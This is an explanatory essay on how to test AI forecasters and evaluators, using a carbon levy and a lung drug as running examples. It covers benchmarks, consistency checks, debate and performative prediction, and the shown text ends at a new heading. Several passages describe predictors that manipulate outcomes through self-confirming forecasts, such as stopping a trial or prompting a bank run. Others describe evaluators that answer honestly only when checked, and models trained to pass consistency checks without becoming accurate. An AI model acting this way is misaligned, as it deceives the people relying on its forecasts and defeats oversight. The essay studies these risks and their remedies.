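In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues published BrainBench, which became a popular example of AI beating scientists at prediction. Each question showed two versions of a neuroscience paper's abstract, one with the real result and one with an altered result. Language models picked the real one 81% of the time, and neuroscientists 63%. But scientists write an abstract after they know the result, so a model could do well by noticing which result fitted the rest of the text. A doctor asking about an unfinished trial can't give the model an abstract written with knowledge of the result.

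Luke Hewitt and colleagues came closer to real prediction the same year. They asked GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 survey experiments in the United States, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. The correlation was just as high for unpublished studies, so memory can't explain it. However, correlation doesn't measure scale. If every prediction were exactly twice the true effect, the correlation would still be 1, but a ministry relying on those predictions would expect twice the cut in emissions that it got.

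An AI's predictions about replications can be compared with those of human forecasters. In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled several projects in which researchers used prediction markets to bet on whether published findings would hold up when someone repeated the study. The markets correctly predicted the outcome for 73% of the 103 findings. Many of those replications are now famous, so asking a current model about them would mostly test its memory.

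Later work has asked models about results without showing them a finished summary. In the biology test by Igoe and colleagues, leading models ranked hypotheses fairly well but gave badly calibrated probabilities. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), models read descriptions of two AI research methods and predicted which would score higher on a given benchmark. GPT-5 was right 61% of the time, and a much smaller model trained on past comparisons was right 77% of the time.

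Part of that gain may not reflect better judgment. Before training, the small model scored only 20% or 30% (Mule and colleagues give both figures), below the 50% expected from random guessing. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to give a valid answer. The test methods also date from the same years as the training methods, so the model could have read about them. Mule and colleagues report that the skill carried over to 705 pairs from other fields, based on papers from 2024 onwards. However, the small model came out in 2025, so it could have seen some of those papers too.

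### From the news to drugs and policies

A system that can predict next month's election may still be poor at predicting what a carbon levy will do by 2035. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) examines how quickly AI's recent forecasting success fades on harder kinds of question. It reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions, and that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the article thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but would not say whether it beat an average smart person.

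Causal questions are harder to test because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The institute is trying to address this problem with Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can replay a saved game many times with one decision changed, measure the effect of that decision and compare it with an AI's forecast. Accurate forecasts would show that a model can distinguish between observing a policy and imposing one, but not that it can predict how real drivers or power companies would behave.

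Long-range forecasts are also hard to check. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that FutureSearch's system, asked whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, gave a probability of 7% after five minutes. Its reasoning was detailed and sensible, but nobody will be able to score the forecast for years.

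Good forecasters can also all make the same mistake in a field that is changing quickly. Astral Codex Ten argues that both people and machines have underestimated AI progress year after year, possibly because they start from past rates and adjust only slightly. This habit works well on most news questions, but it could mislead them about the effects of a levy of €80 a tonne, when most of the evidence comes from much lower prices.

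A good test is feasible for drugs. If CT Open's later rounds are about as large as the first two, three of them would include enough trials to distinguish the evaluator in the earlier example from a base-rate guesser. The organisers would need to collect probabilities and ask specialists the same questions. Very few of the trials would be about lung disease, so a doctor would still have to assume that the evaluator's skill in cancer or cardiology carries over.

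The tests described here are much less informative for policies. Questions on ForecastBench, Metaculus and Kalshi are mostly about whether something will happen, and hardly ever about what a policy caused. Waiting for 660 national carbon levies is not feasible, but researchers run randomised trials of smaller measures, such as electricity prices that vary by time of day or grants for home insulation. An evaluator and energy economists could both register a predicted effect for each trial before the results come in. This would show how well the evaluator predicts households' responses to prices, but not whether it can predict when a parliament will repeal a levy.

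## Checking answers that no outcome will settle

Nobody will find out whether the carbon levy would have cut emissions by 5% if parliament votes it down, and if it passes, nobody will see what emissions would have been without it. The lung drug's effect on survival over 20 years will become known too late for the patients asking about it now. If two theories of how the drug works predict the same results for every test anyone can run, no result will decide between them.

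Bengio and colleagues call a statement observable if someone might observe it directly or deduce it from direct observations. Statements about what people intend, think or believe usually aren't observable in this sense. For such statements, their case for the predictor's accuracy is only that, with enough computing power, it will correctly judge whether the posterior lies within a given range. The predictor could do that perfectly and still be wrong about what drivers believe, because the posterior itself can be wrong.

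### Randomised and natural experiments

A government that plans to introduce a levy everywhere can still choose at random which regions start first. If 20 of its 40 regions start in 2028 and the rest in 2030, the difference between the two groups in 2029 is an estimate of the levy's early effect.

That estimate will be noisy, but it can still score forecasts fairly. Let m be the effect an evaluator predicted, e the true effect and s the standard error of the measured effect. If the measurement is right on average, the expected squared difference between prediction and measurement is

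(m − e)² + s².

The noise adds the same amount to everyone's expected score, so the forecaster closest to the truth still has the best one. If changes in emissions vary between regions with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, s is about 1.9 points. When the true cut is 6%, someone who predicted 5% can expect a score of 4.6, and someone who predicted 10% can expect 19.6. One such trial could not reliably separate predictions two points apart.

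The trial also can't show everything a ministry wants to know. Firms in the late regions know that the levy is coming and may start cutting emissions early, which would make the measured effect too small. A result from 2029 is also only weak evidence about the levy's effect in 2035.

In a natural experiment, an accident replaces random assignment, such as when a court suspends a levy in some regions but not in others. A tester can ask the predictor to estimate the effect without giving it the results, then compare the estimate with them. Developers training a predictor from scratch on dated records could leave out everything written after the court's decision, but they would have to repeat the training for each experiment. Nobody can reliably remove what an existing language model has learned, so the tester needs experiments whose results came out after the model was trained.

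Natural experiments are rarely as random as a lottery. If the measured effect is too high by b on average, the expected score becomes (m − e − b)² + s². Suppose factories move from the regions with the levy to those without it, which adds 3 points to the apparent cut. The true effect is 6%, but an evaluator that predicts 9% now gets the best expected score. An evaluator that had learned the same bias from earlier studies would therefore score well. Testers should use several natural experiments that are likely to be biased in different ways.

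### Giving every option a small chance

When a ministry chooses between policies, it learns the result of only the one it picks. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that nobody can score the forecasts for the other policies, and that the forecaster can therefore gain more from some choices than from others. This gives the forecaster a reason to steer the ministry's choice.

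Their remedy is the random choice behind the scaled-up payouts described earlier. The ministry selects option i with probability πᵢ, which must be above zero, and divides the score sᵢ for that option's forecast by πᵢ. The expert's expected total is

Σ πᵢ × (sᵢ ÷ πᵢ) = Σ sᵢ.

The probabilities cancel out, so the expert can't gain by changing them. Wang and Pfeiffer add that forecasters don't need to know the rule, as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen.

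A predictor without a stake would not need this incentive, but the random draw would still help a tester. If 100 towns always followed the evaluator's advice and it wrongly dismissed home insulation grants, no town would try them and nobody would discover the mistake.

Suppose about 100 towns each choose between two measures by a draw that picks the one with the better forecast 95% of the time. If that measure cuts emissions by 6% and the other by 4%, the draw lowers the average cut by only 0.1 percentage points. But it produces only about five results for the less favoured measures, and each counts 20 times in the score, so one unusual town could dominate the test. Raising the chance of the less favoured measure to 20% would produce about 20 results, each counting five times, but would lower the average cut by 0.4 points.

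Towns might accept this, but a parliament is unlikely to let a lottery select a national levy that its members expect to be worse. In a later article, *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen and colleagues also describe a method in which one expert only recommends an action. That would leave the ministry with no forecasts for the rejected options.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking experts to forecast something observable that stands in for each option's consequences. The decision maker can then always take the best option, because the experts' scores no longer depend on the choice. For example, experts could forecast the results of small pilots of two policies, which would be known whichever policy the government adopted nationally. The forecasts would be useful only to the extent that the pilots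 indicated how the full policies would perform.

### Early results in place of late ones

Doctors have long used such stand-ins, which they call surrogate endpoints. A trial of the lung drug measures lung capacity after a year because measuring survival would take much longer.

Surrogates can mislead badly. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with many irregular beats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in about 1,500 patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. An evaluator that perfectly predicted the drugs' effect on heartbeats could still have recommended them, even though they more than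 doubled the death rate.

Irregular beats did predict death, but the drugs also affected survival in other ways. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict condition for a good surrogate. Once we know a patient's result on the early measure, knowing which treatment they received should not improve our prediction of the late outcome. The lung drug would fail this test if it preserved lung capacity but damaged the liver, as BMS-986020 appeared to do.

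Several early measures together can predict a later effect better than one. Susan Athey and her colleagues reanalysed a job-training experiment in California and found that employment in the first year and a half could have predicted the programme's effect on employment over nine years. For the levy, a ministry could combine fuel sales, new car registrations and power-station closures up to 2030. Car registrations are especially useful because drivers replace their cars slowly, so fuel sales alone would miss much of the later effect. But none of these measures would account for a repeal of the levy in 2032.

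Before the levy starts, the ministry should ask the evaluator to forecast the 2030 results and to state how they would change its forecast for 2035. Suppose the evaluator gives the levy a 46% chance of meeting the 2035 target and gives the 2030 figures an even chance of being good. It would raise its 2035 forecast to 70% if those figures were good and lower it to 30% if they were bad. The two revised forecasts average 50%, not 46%, so the ministry knows in 2028 that at least one of these probabilities is wrong.

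### Contradictions between answers

Asking an evaluator related questions can reveal contradictions in its answers on any subject, including policies that nobody will adopt. Let A be "parliament keeps the levy until 2035" and B be "emissions in 2035 are at least 5% lower than they would have been without it". If the evaluator gives A a 60% chance and B a 50% chance given A, it should give "A and B" a 30% chance. If it gives 40%, at least one of the three answers is wrong.

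Anyone who could trade at these probabilities would make a guaranteed profit. They buy half a contract on A for 30 cents and a contract on B given A for 50 cents, which refunds the price if A is false. They also sell a contract on "A and B" for 40 cents, so they spend 40 cents overall. If parliament keeps the levy, the half contract on A pays 50 cents and the other two cancel out. If it doesn't, they get the 50-cent refund. They make 10 cents either way. This set of bets is a Dutch book, and a set of probabilities is coherent if nobody can make one against it.

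*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used guaranteed profits like this to score ten kinds of consistency check. A model failed a check if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving a statement 50% and its negation 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed often. The table shows how often it failed on questions from forecasting sites, and how closely each kind of inconsistency correlated with poor Brier scores across the models tested.

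| Check | o1-mini's failures | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation add up to 100% | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A paraphrase gets the same answer | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The answer equals the average over another event | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The check on A and B predicted accuracy best. Across all ten checks, inconsistency had a correlation with Brier scores of 0.62 on questions from the forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions from the news. However, the models' error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with those Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, so much of the link may reflect that better models do better at everything. A second measure of inconsistency gave stronger correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. The models tested are now old.

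Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's returns on shares. The profit a bettor could guarantee against each model ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar bet, while Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models were usually more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). But coherence depended heavily on the prompt, and irrelevant details could make it ten times worse. Testers should therefore check an evaluator on the kind of files it will receive in use.

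The best current models do much better on the averaging rule tested in *Latent Coherence*. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from those implied by its other answers by an average of only 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. The gaps were larger for several other models, and more reasoning did not reduce them. Some gaps came mostly from changes in wording, so averaging several versions of the question would help. But many of Gemini 3.8 Flash's contradictions persisted however the question was worded.

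One of the contradictions came from the same mistake that would mislead a minister about the regions and their policy. When asked how often batteries would keep their capacity if a technician imposed slow charging, DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67%, which was the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Its own answers to the component questions implied the correct figure, 60.5%. A ministry could check a model's answers about a levy in the same way, without waiting for the levy's results.

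Within each model, the direct answers with large gaps had average errors two to five times as large as those with small gaps, so a ministry could use the gap to decide which answers need a closer look. But a large gap doesn't show whether to believe the direct answer or the component answers. When the two disagreed substantially, the component answers gave the better estimate 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

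Making the answers consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, but this didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other kinds of check. They also note that a forecaster who always says 50% passes the checks on negation, paraphrase and averaging. That forecaster would fail the check that the probability of A and B equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A, because 50% of 50% is 25%.

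*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) had more success by using the reasons behind each forecast. The system writes related versions of a question, such as its opposite or one with a stricter target, and GPT-5.1 answers each one separately. A smaller model then reads all the answers and reasons together and revises the probabilities. This cut measured contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasons, the score improved by only 2.7%. A language model not trained for the task removed every measured contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse.

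Yuan and colleagues trained the smaller model on real outcomes as well as on consistency, so their gain doesn't show that training on consistency alone would improve forecasts about policies nobody adopts. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes penalising incoherence directly, which needs no outcomes. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could learn to satisfy the checks without becoming more accurate. The same caution applies to LawZero's predictor, whose training would penalise contradictions. Passing these tests would show that its training had worked as intended, but it would be weaker evidence of accuracy than a pass from a model not trained for consistency.

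### Reading the reasons and arguing about them

Readers can find mistakes in an evaluator's explanation that they couldn't find from its probabilities alone. If the explanation includes the claim that carbon levies have always survived changes of government, a reader who remembers that Australia repealed its levy can correct it. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a person or another AI could keep asking why each argument is justified, as scientists do when they review each other's work.

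The stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. The ministry can test this by changing a reason and asking again. In the earlier table of possibilities for the levy, the 25% weight on repeal and overlapping policies is one stated reason the answer was only 46%. If the file ruled both out, the answer should rise to about 60%. If it stays at 46%, that row probably had little effect on the answer.

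Bengio and colleagues argue that a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion must contradict the probabilities of its own steps, and that training would penalise this. That would expose a crude rationalisation, but a bias can also be spread evenly over the steps. Suppose a forecast depends on five steps in a row, each with a true probability of 90%. The conclusion then has a probability of 59%. An evaluator that rates each step at 85% gets 44%. Its probabilities are consistent, and a reader would find it hard to object to any single step. Training would still penalise the bias if there were plenty of data on those steps, but data may be scarce for a policy that nobody has tried.

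In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. In 2024 Akbir Khan and his colleagues tested this with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

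The judges in that experiment had a lot to gain from quotations because only the debaters had the text. Zachary Kenton and his colleagues found that debate also beat direct answers by the judge on other tasks of this kind, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. A debate about the levy is therefore more likely to help a minister who hasn't read the studies than a climate economist who has.

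In 2025, Salman Rahman and his colleagues tested AI debate on disputed factual claims about COVID-19. Debate improved people's accuracy by about 10% compared with advice from a single AI. Sceptics improved, though less than people with mainstream views. The researchers could measure this only because they knew which claims were true. If parliament rejects a levy, nobody can check the debaters' claims about what it would have done. And if both debaters have learned the same mistake from the literature, neither will point it out.

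Debate can still turn part of an unanswerable question into questions that evidence can answer. If one side says that voters tolerate levies once they receive a rebate, the other can ask which countries have tried this combination and what happened. A researcher can then check those cases.

### Consistent, well argued and wrong

In the earlier example, one evaluator gave the levy a 46% chance of meeting its target, and another, who thought repeal more likely, gave it 34%. Both could pass every consistency check and defend their weights in a debate, but at most one can have the right weights. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster is perfectly coherent, because coherence depends only on how the answers fit together.

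An evaluator with a stake in the answer can also pass these checks. If a developer made an evaluator favor levies by giving it optimistic beliefs about drivers, every later answer could follow logically from those beliefs. The checks therefore need to include an independent fact, such as a measurement of how drivers responded when a levy began.

### What a good record is worth

A record on questions with known answers is most informative when people choose at random which answers to check. Suppose an evaluator predicts the effects of 200 local measures, and the government then runs accurate trials of 40 of them, chosen at random. If none of those 40 predictions is badly wrong, the government can be 95% confident that at most about 6% of all 200 predictions are badly wrong. The result covers the 160 untested measures too, because any of them could have been chosen.

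The draw also protects against an evaluator that answers honestly only when it expects someone to check. Without a draw, the evaluator can often tell from a question's wording whether anyone will be able to check its answer. An outcome will settle "Will emissions fall next year?" but not "Would emissions have fallen without the levy?" A good record on the first kind of question is evidence of skill, but weaker evidence of honesty on the second kind.

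A lottery cannot select 2035 emissions for a test held in 2028, because the outcome is not yet known. Testers can instead measure how quickly an evaluator's accuracy declines across forecasts one, three and five years ahead. To test a theory about how the lung drug works, they can score its predictions for experiments where rival theories predict different results, such as the blood test for inflammation. Success would support the theory over those rivals, but not over one that predicts the same results.

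The relevance of an evaluator's track record to a new question also depends on whether the same causes are at work. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor's model of every future event to reuse a causal mechanism from some past event. Drivers have responded to changes in fuel prices many times, so an evaluator that has predicted those responses well deserves some trust when it predicts how they will respond to the levy. Few parliaments have had to decide whether to keep a levy of €80 a tonne for seven years, so the same record gives almost no reason to trust the weight it gives to repeal.

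## When publishing the answer changes the outcome

A forecast that the levy will be repealed could help bring the repeal about. If firms trust it, they may put off buying cleaner equipment. The levy then costs them more, and they have more reason to lobby against it. Researchers use the term "performative prediction", from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), for a prediction whose publication changes the outcome. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the change can make the prediction come true or make it wrong. In either case, proper scoring rules no longer guarantee that an honest forecast gets the best score.

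For many scientific questions, such as whether the lung drug slows the loss of lung capacity, publishing an answer doesn't change the outcome. But a published answer can affect whether regulators approve the drug, because someone has to pay for the trial first and the answer may influence their decision.

### A forecast that can stop a trial

Suppose investors will fund the drug's phase 3 trial only if the evaluator publishes at least a 40% chance of approval. The chance is 50% if they fund the trial and zero if they don't.

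| Published chance | Do investors pay? | Actual chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No | 0% | 0 |
| 30% | No | 0% | 0.09 |
| 45% | Yes | 50% | 0.253 |
| 50% | Yes | 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | Yes | 50% | 0.29 |

Two answers, 0% and 50%, confirm themselves. Bengio and colleagues want published answers to have this property, which they write as

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

Here Q is the predictor's probability and Q̃ is the published answer. The equation means that q must still be the predictor's answer after the predictor accounts for the effect of publishing q. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such an answer a fixed point and treat it as the standard of honesty, because readers can rely on it after seeing it.

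Both 0% and 50% meet that standard, but 0% earns a better Brier score, so a system rewarded for accuracy would do best by answering 0% and stopping the trial. If it did this to 100 drugs, regulators would approve none and its track record would look perfect, although about 50 could have succeeded. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the truth.

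The bias is towards predictable outcomes, which are not always bad. Suppose firms buy cleaner equipment if the published chance that the levy lasts until 2035 is at least 60%. The levy has an 80% chance of lasting if they buy the equipment and a 30% chance if they don't. Either figure would be accurate if published, but 80% has the lower expected Brier score (0.16, against 0.21 for 30%). The reward for accuracy therefore favours the levy this time, and the levy's opponents would have good reason to object.

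The answer with the best expected score may not be honest. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and give a formula for how readers react. Under this formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are fixed points, meaning that each would be accurate if published. But the AI would get its best expected Brier score by announcing that a run is certain, which would make the actual chance about 95%. The researchers prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can favor a dishonest forecast in this way, even when there is only one fixed point. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring answer as close as they like to a fixed point, provided the forecast's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

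LawZero rules out such rewards through consequence invariance, but other developers could introduce them by accident. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists economic competition as one way this could happen. If health services keep buying whichever forecasting system has the best record, they will favour systems whose forecasts lead to uncertain trials being stopped, even if nobody meant to train a system to do that.

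Repeated retraining can also entrench an answer. If a system first publishes 45% for the lung trial, about half of such drugs will succeed, and retraining will move its answer to 50%, where it will stay. If it first publishes 30%, there will be no approvals, and retraining will move its answer to 0%. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that such retraining can even settle on the answer with the largest expected error.

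### When no answer confirms itself

Publishing a forecast can prevent the outcome it predicts. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and then looks wrong because of them.

Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the forecast for these patients is above 70%, they get the extra care and the forecast turns out far too high; if it is 70% or less, they don't get the care and it turns out too low. A forecast of exactly 70% scores best, but patients who receive it get no extra care, and 90% of them die.

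If no answer would be accurate once published, Bengio and colleagues would allow the system to publish the one closest to the outcome it produces. In the hospital example, that is also 70%, which misses the resulting death rate by 20 percentage points, while any higher forecast misses by at least 50. LawZero's guardrail might not block that forecast, because it compares the harm from publishing an answer with the harm from withholding it. Patients with a 70% forecast get no extra care, so if patients without a forecast get none either, publishing 70% adds no harm.

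A forecast of 90% would save most of these patients, but it would be false once the hospital acted on it. No single probability can be both an effective warning and an accurate forecast here. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that when we ask an AI about future risks, we want a warning like the 90% forecast, which leads people to prevent the harm it predicts.

### Publishing an answer for each decision

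The hospital could instead publish two probabilities, 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Both remain true whatever the doctors decide. Likewise, investors could see that the lung drug has a 50% chance of approval if they fund the trial and none if they don't.

This works well when one person or committee makes the decision and the forecast affects the outcome mainly through that decision. It works less well for the levy, where thousands of firms respond in different ways. A forecast that depends on how many firms buy cleaner equipment can still influence that number.

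Separate answers also have the same problem as decision markets, because nobody can check the forecast for a rejected option. Hudson points out that a system scored for accuracy would do best in the hospital example by reporting 90% without extra care and more than 90% with it, so that doctors withhold the care. Similarly, an evaluator could give the lung drug a 10% chance if funded, and investors would then decline to fund it.

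### Making predictors compete

Hudson's remedy is to ask two or more predictors and score each one by how much it beats the others. With two predictors and the Brier score, each one's reward is

reward = rival's Brier score − own Brier score.

If both predictors honestly give the lung drug a 50% chance if funded, each has an expected Brier score of 0.25 and an expected reward of zero. Cancelling the trial would improve both Brier scores to zero but leave both rewards at zero, so neither predictor gains from making the outcome easier to predict.

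Suppose one predictor claims that the chance is only 10%. Under one of Hudson's decision rules, investors act on the more favourable forecast for each option, so they fund the trial. The dishonest predictor's expected Brier score is 0.41 and its rival's is 0.25, so its expected loss is 0.16. If it exaggerated the drug's chances instead, its rival could again gain by telling the truth.

Hudson proves that when every predictor does the best it can against the others, the decision maker gets the option they prefer and an honest forecast for it. Only scores that add up to zero can achieve this. In a toy environment, training with these scores also removed manipulative behaviour that models had already learned, and did so faster than simply removing the incentive to manipulate.

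These results assume that all the predictors have the true probabilities. In practice, a predictor with better information than its rival about an option would gain from getting that option chosen. As in a debate, neither would correct a mistake that both had learned. LawZero could not train its predictor this way in any case, because the rewards depend on what happens after publication. The method is more useful to companies that already train forecasting systems on real outcomes.

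### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a "counterfactual oracle" in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. A random mechanism hides a small share of the system's answers from everyone, and an automatic process later scores only those. A hidden answer can't influence anyone, so an honest answer again scores best. Published answers earn no reward, so the system has no incentive to manipulate readers and answers every question as though nobody would read the answer. Armstrong (2019) adds in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that the approach can work with a plain sequence predictor that has no reward to maximise.

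The method can fail badly on the lung trial. If nobody sees a forecast, investors don't pay, so the honest answer for a hidden forecast is 0%. Publishing that answer then stops the trial. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone tests it whenever the answer is hidden. A funder would have to promise to pay for those trials. If the method hid 1% of answers, developers would need 10,000 questions to get 100 scored results.

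Published answers can also be wrong because they affect the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have been right. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

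Hiding one system's answer also requires that nobody then put the same question to a second system. Otherwise, the first system would learn to predict a world that the second one's answer had influenced. This rule is easy to enforce within one laboratory but hard to enforce when several companies sell forecasts about the same drug.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which the hidden answers exist only in the AI's planning model, so users don't have to give up any real answers. For answers that people will read, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone sees it. A doctor could follow this advice by asking about the drug's effect on lung capacity without mentioning approval.

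### Can a predictor ignore its own influence?

People want forecasts so they can act on them, and a predictor that doesn't account for its own influence will be wrong whenever they do. The experiment with the 26 companies shows that this is a sound objection to the counterfactual oracle.

LawZero replies that its predictor would still learn what effects its answers have. During training, Fornasiere and colleagues would ask it how likely an event would be "if you were to output q", for many values of q. For the lung trial, it should answer 0% when q is 30% and 50% when q is 50%. Ordinary code outside the predictor, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, then looks for a value of q that equals the predictor's answer, such as 50% in this case. The predictor answers questions about possible publications but doesn't choose between them.

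For this to work, the predictor has to treat publication as something imposed on the world rather than as evidence about it. If someone asks what would happen after a published forecast of 90%, the predictor should change its predictions about investors but not about the drug. Otherwise, it might infer that evaluators publish 90% only when the evidence is excellent, and therefore that the drug must be very good. That would repeat the minister's mistake about the regions and their policy. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding to the training data artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes, so that the predictor can learn the difference.

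Fornasiere and colleagues concede that getting accurate answers to these "what if" questions "remains an open problem". One difficulty is that no investor has ever seen a forecast from a trained Scientist AI. The predictor would have to infer investors' reactions from how they treat human analysts, and those reactions could change as they come to trust it. Even a small error could make the forecast false, because publishing 50% would stop the trial if investors turned out to require 55% instead of 40%.

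Safety is another reason to want an oracle that is truly blind to every effect of its predictions. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes such an oracle as ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and adds that nobody yet knows how to make one more likely through training. LawZero's predictor should be more accurate than a blind one, but the case for its safety depends more on the argument that training will not give it a preference about outcomes.

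### Who should choose between self-confirming answers

A predictor with no stake in the outcome can establish that forecasts of 0% and 50% would each be accurate if published, but it has no basis for preferring either. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to explicit, audited rules in the scaffold. They would allow, for example, rules that choose an answer based on the training objective, calibration on fixed data, or the lower predicted chance of a specified harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores the answers' consequences, such as picking the one that "commits the least about the future".

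The choice of rule makes a large difference in the examples above. The table takes "commits the least" to mean closest to 50%.

| Rule | Lung trial | Bank run |
|---|---|---|
| Best expected accuracy | 0% | 10% or 90%, which tie |
| Least commitment about the future | 50% | 60% |
| Lowest predicted harm | Depends on the harm | 10% |

The rule that ignores consequences happens to save the trial, but it makes a bank run six times as likely as it would be after a forecast of 10%. The harm rule works well for the bank, but for the trial someone has to decide which harm counts. An answer of 0% is safer if that harm is injury from the drug's side effects, while 50% is safer if it is patients going without treatment.

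*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes the need for accuracy from the desire to influence events towards a particular outcome. Whoever chooses between self-confirming answers is influencing events, even though each answer would be accurate once published. The people who make that choice should therefore be accountable for the outcome, and neither LawZero nor the company that runs the evaluator is.

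For the lung trial, the evaluator can publish both conditional probabilities and leave the decision to investors. For the levy, parliament could appoint an independent body to set the rule before anyone sees the forecasts. The ministry that drafted the levy should not set the rule, because it would have an incentive to choose 80% over 30%. The body should also publish the answer it rejected, so that firms know the levy's prospects depend partly on what they do.

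The bank case is harder, because telling depositors that publishing a 90% forecast would also have made it accurate might start the run. A financial regulator could reasonably keep that information confidential for a time, as long as auditors can see it and check that the regulator followed its own rule.

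## Going from a probability to a decision

Suppose an evaluator gives the lung drug a 50% chance of working, and everyone trusts that figure. A health service still can't decide whether to approve the drug from that figure alone, because the decision also depends on how much good the drug does if it works and how much harm it does if it doesn't.

Call the benefit B and the harm H, both compared with rejecting the drug, and let p be the probability that it works. Approval is the better choice on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means

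p > H ÷ (B + H).

Patients with mild disease who are stable on standard care have little to gain, and a useless drug could still damage their livers. If B is 2 and H is 3, the threshold is 60%, so the service should reject the drug for them. Patients who are getting worse despite standard care have more to gain and less to lose. If B is 3 and H is 1, the threshold is 25%, so the service should approve the drug for them.

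The service doesn't need exact values for B and H, because it should approve the drug whenever the ratio of harm to benefit is lower than the odds that the drug works. If the probability is 50%, the odds are 1 to 1, so a committee only has to agree whether the harm is smaller than the benefit. If it is 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, so members can disagree about the ratio and still all vote to approve, as long as each thinks the harm is less than four times the benefit.

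The rule treats every drug as either working or useless, which can be misleading. Suppose two drugs each have a 50% chance of saving 60 ml of lung capacity a year. Otherwise, the first saves 40 ml and the second saves nothing. Both have a 50% chance of passing the 50 ml test, but the first saves 50 ml on average and the second only 30 ml. A committee should therefore ask for the probabilities of several effect sizes.

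### Waiting for another trial

The service could also wait for more evidence. Suppose another trial would have an 80% chance of succeeding if the drug works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. A success would raise the probability that the drug works from 50% to 89%, and a failure would lower it to 18%. Either result would settle the decision for both groups of patients.

There is a 40% chance that the drug works and passes the trial, and a 5% chance that it is useless and passes anyway. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × B − 0.05 × H, before accounting for the delay. If the trial takes two of the ten years in which patients would use the drug, that value falls by a fifth.

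| Choice | Mild disease | Worsening disease |
|---|---|---|
| Reject now | 0 | 0 |
| Approve now | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Wait, ignoring the delay | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| Wait two years out of ten | 0.52 | 0.92 |

The service should wait for the trial before treating mild disease, but approve the drug now for patients who are getting worse. A trial has no value for a decision that its result can't change. If the drug already had a 95% chance of working, even a failed trial would leave that chance at 81%, and the service would still give the drug to patients who are getting worse.

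LawZero's system would not ask for the trial itself, so the health service has to remember that waiting is an option.

### When some people gain and others lose

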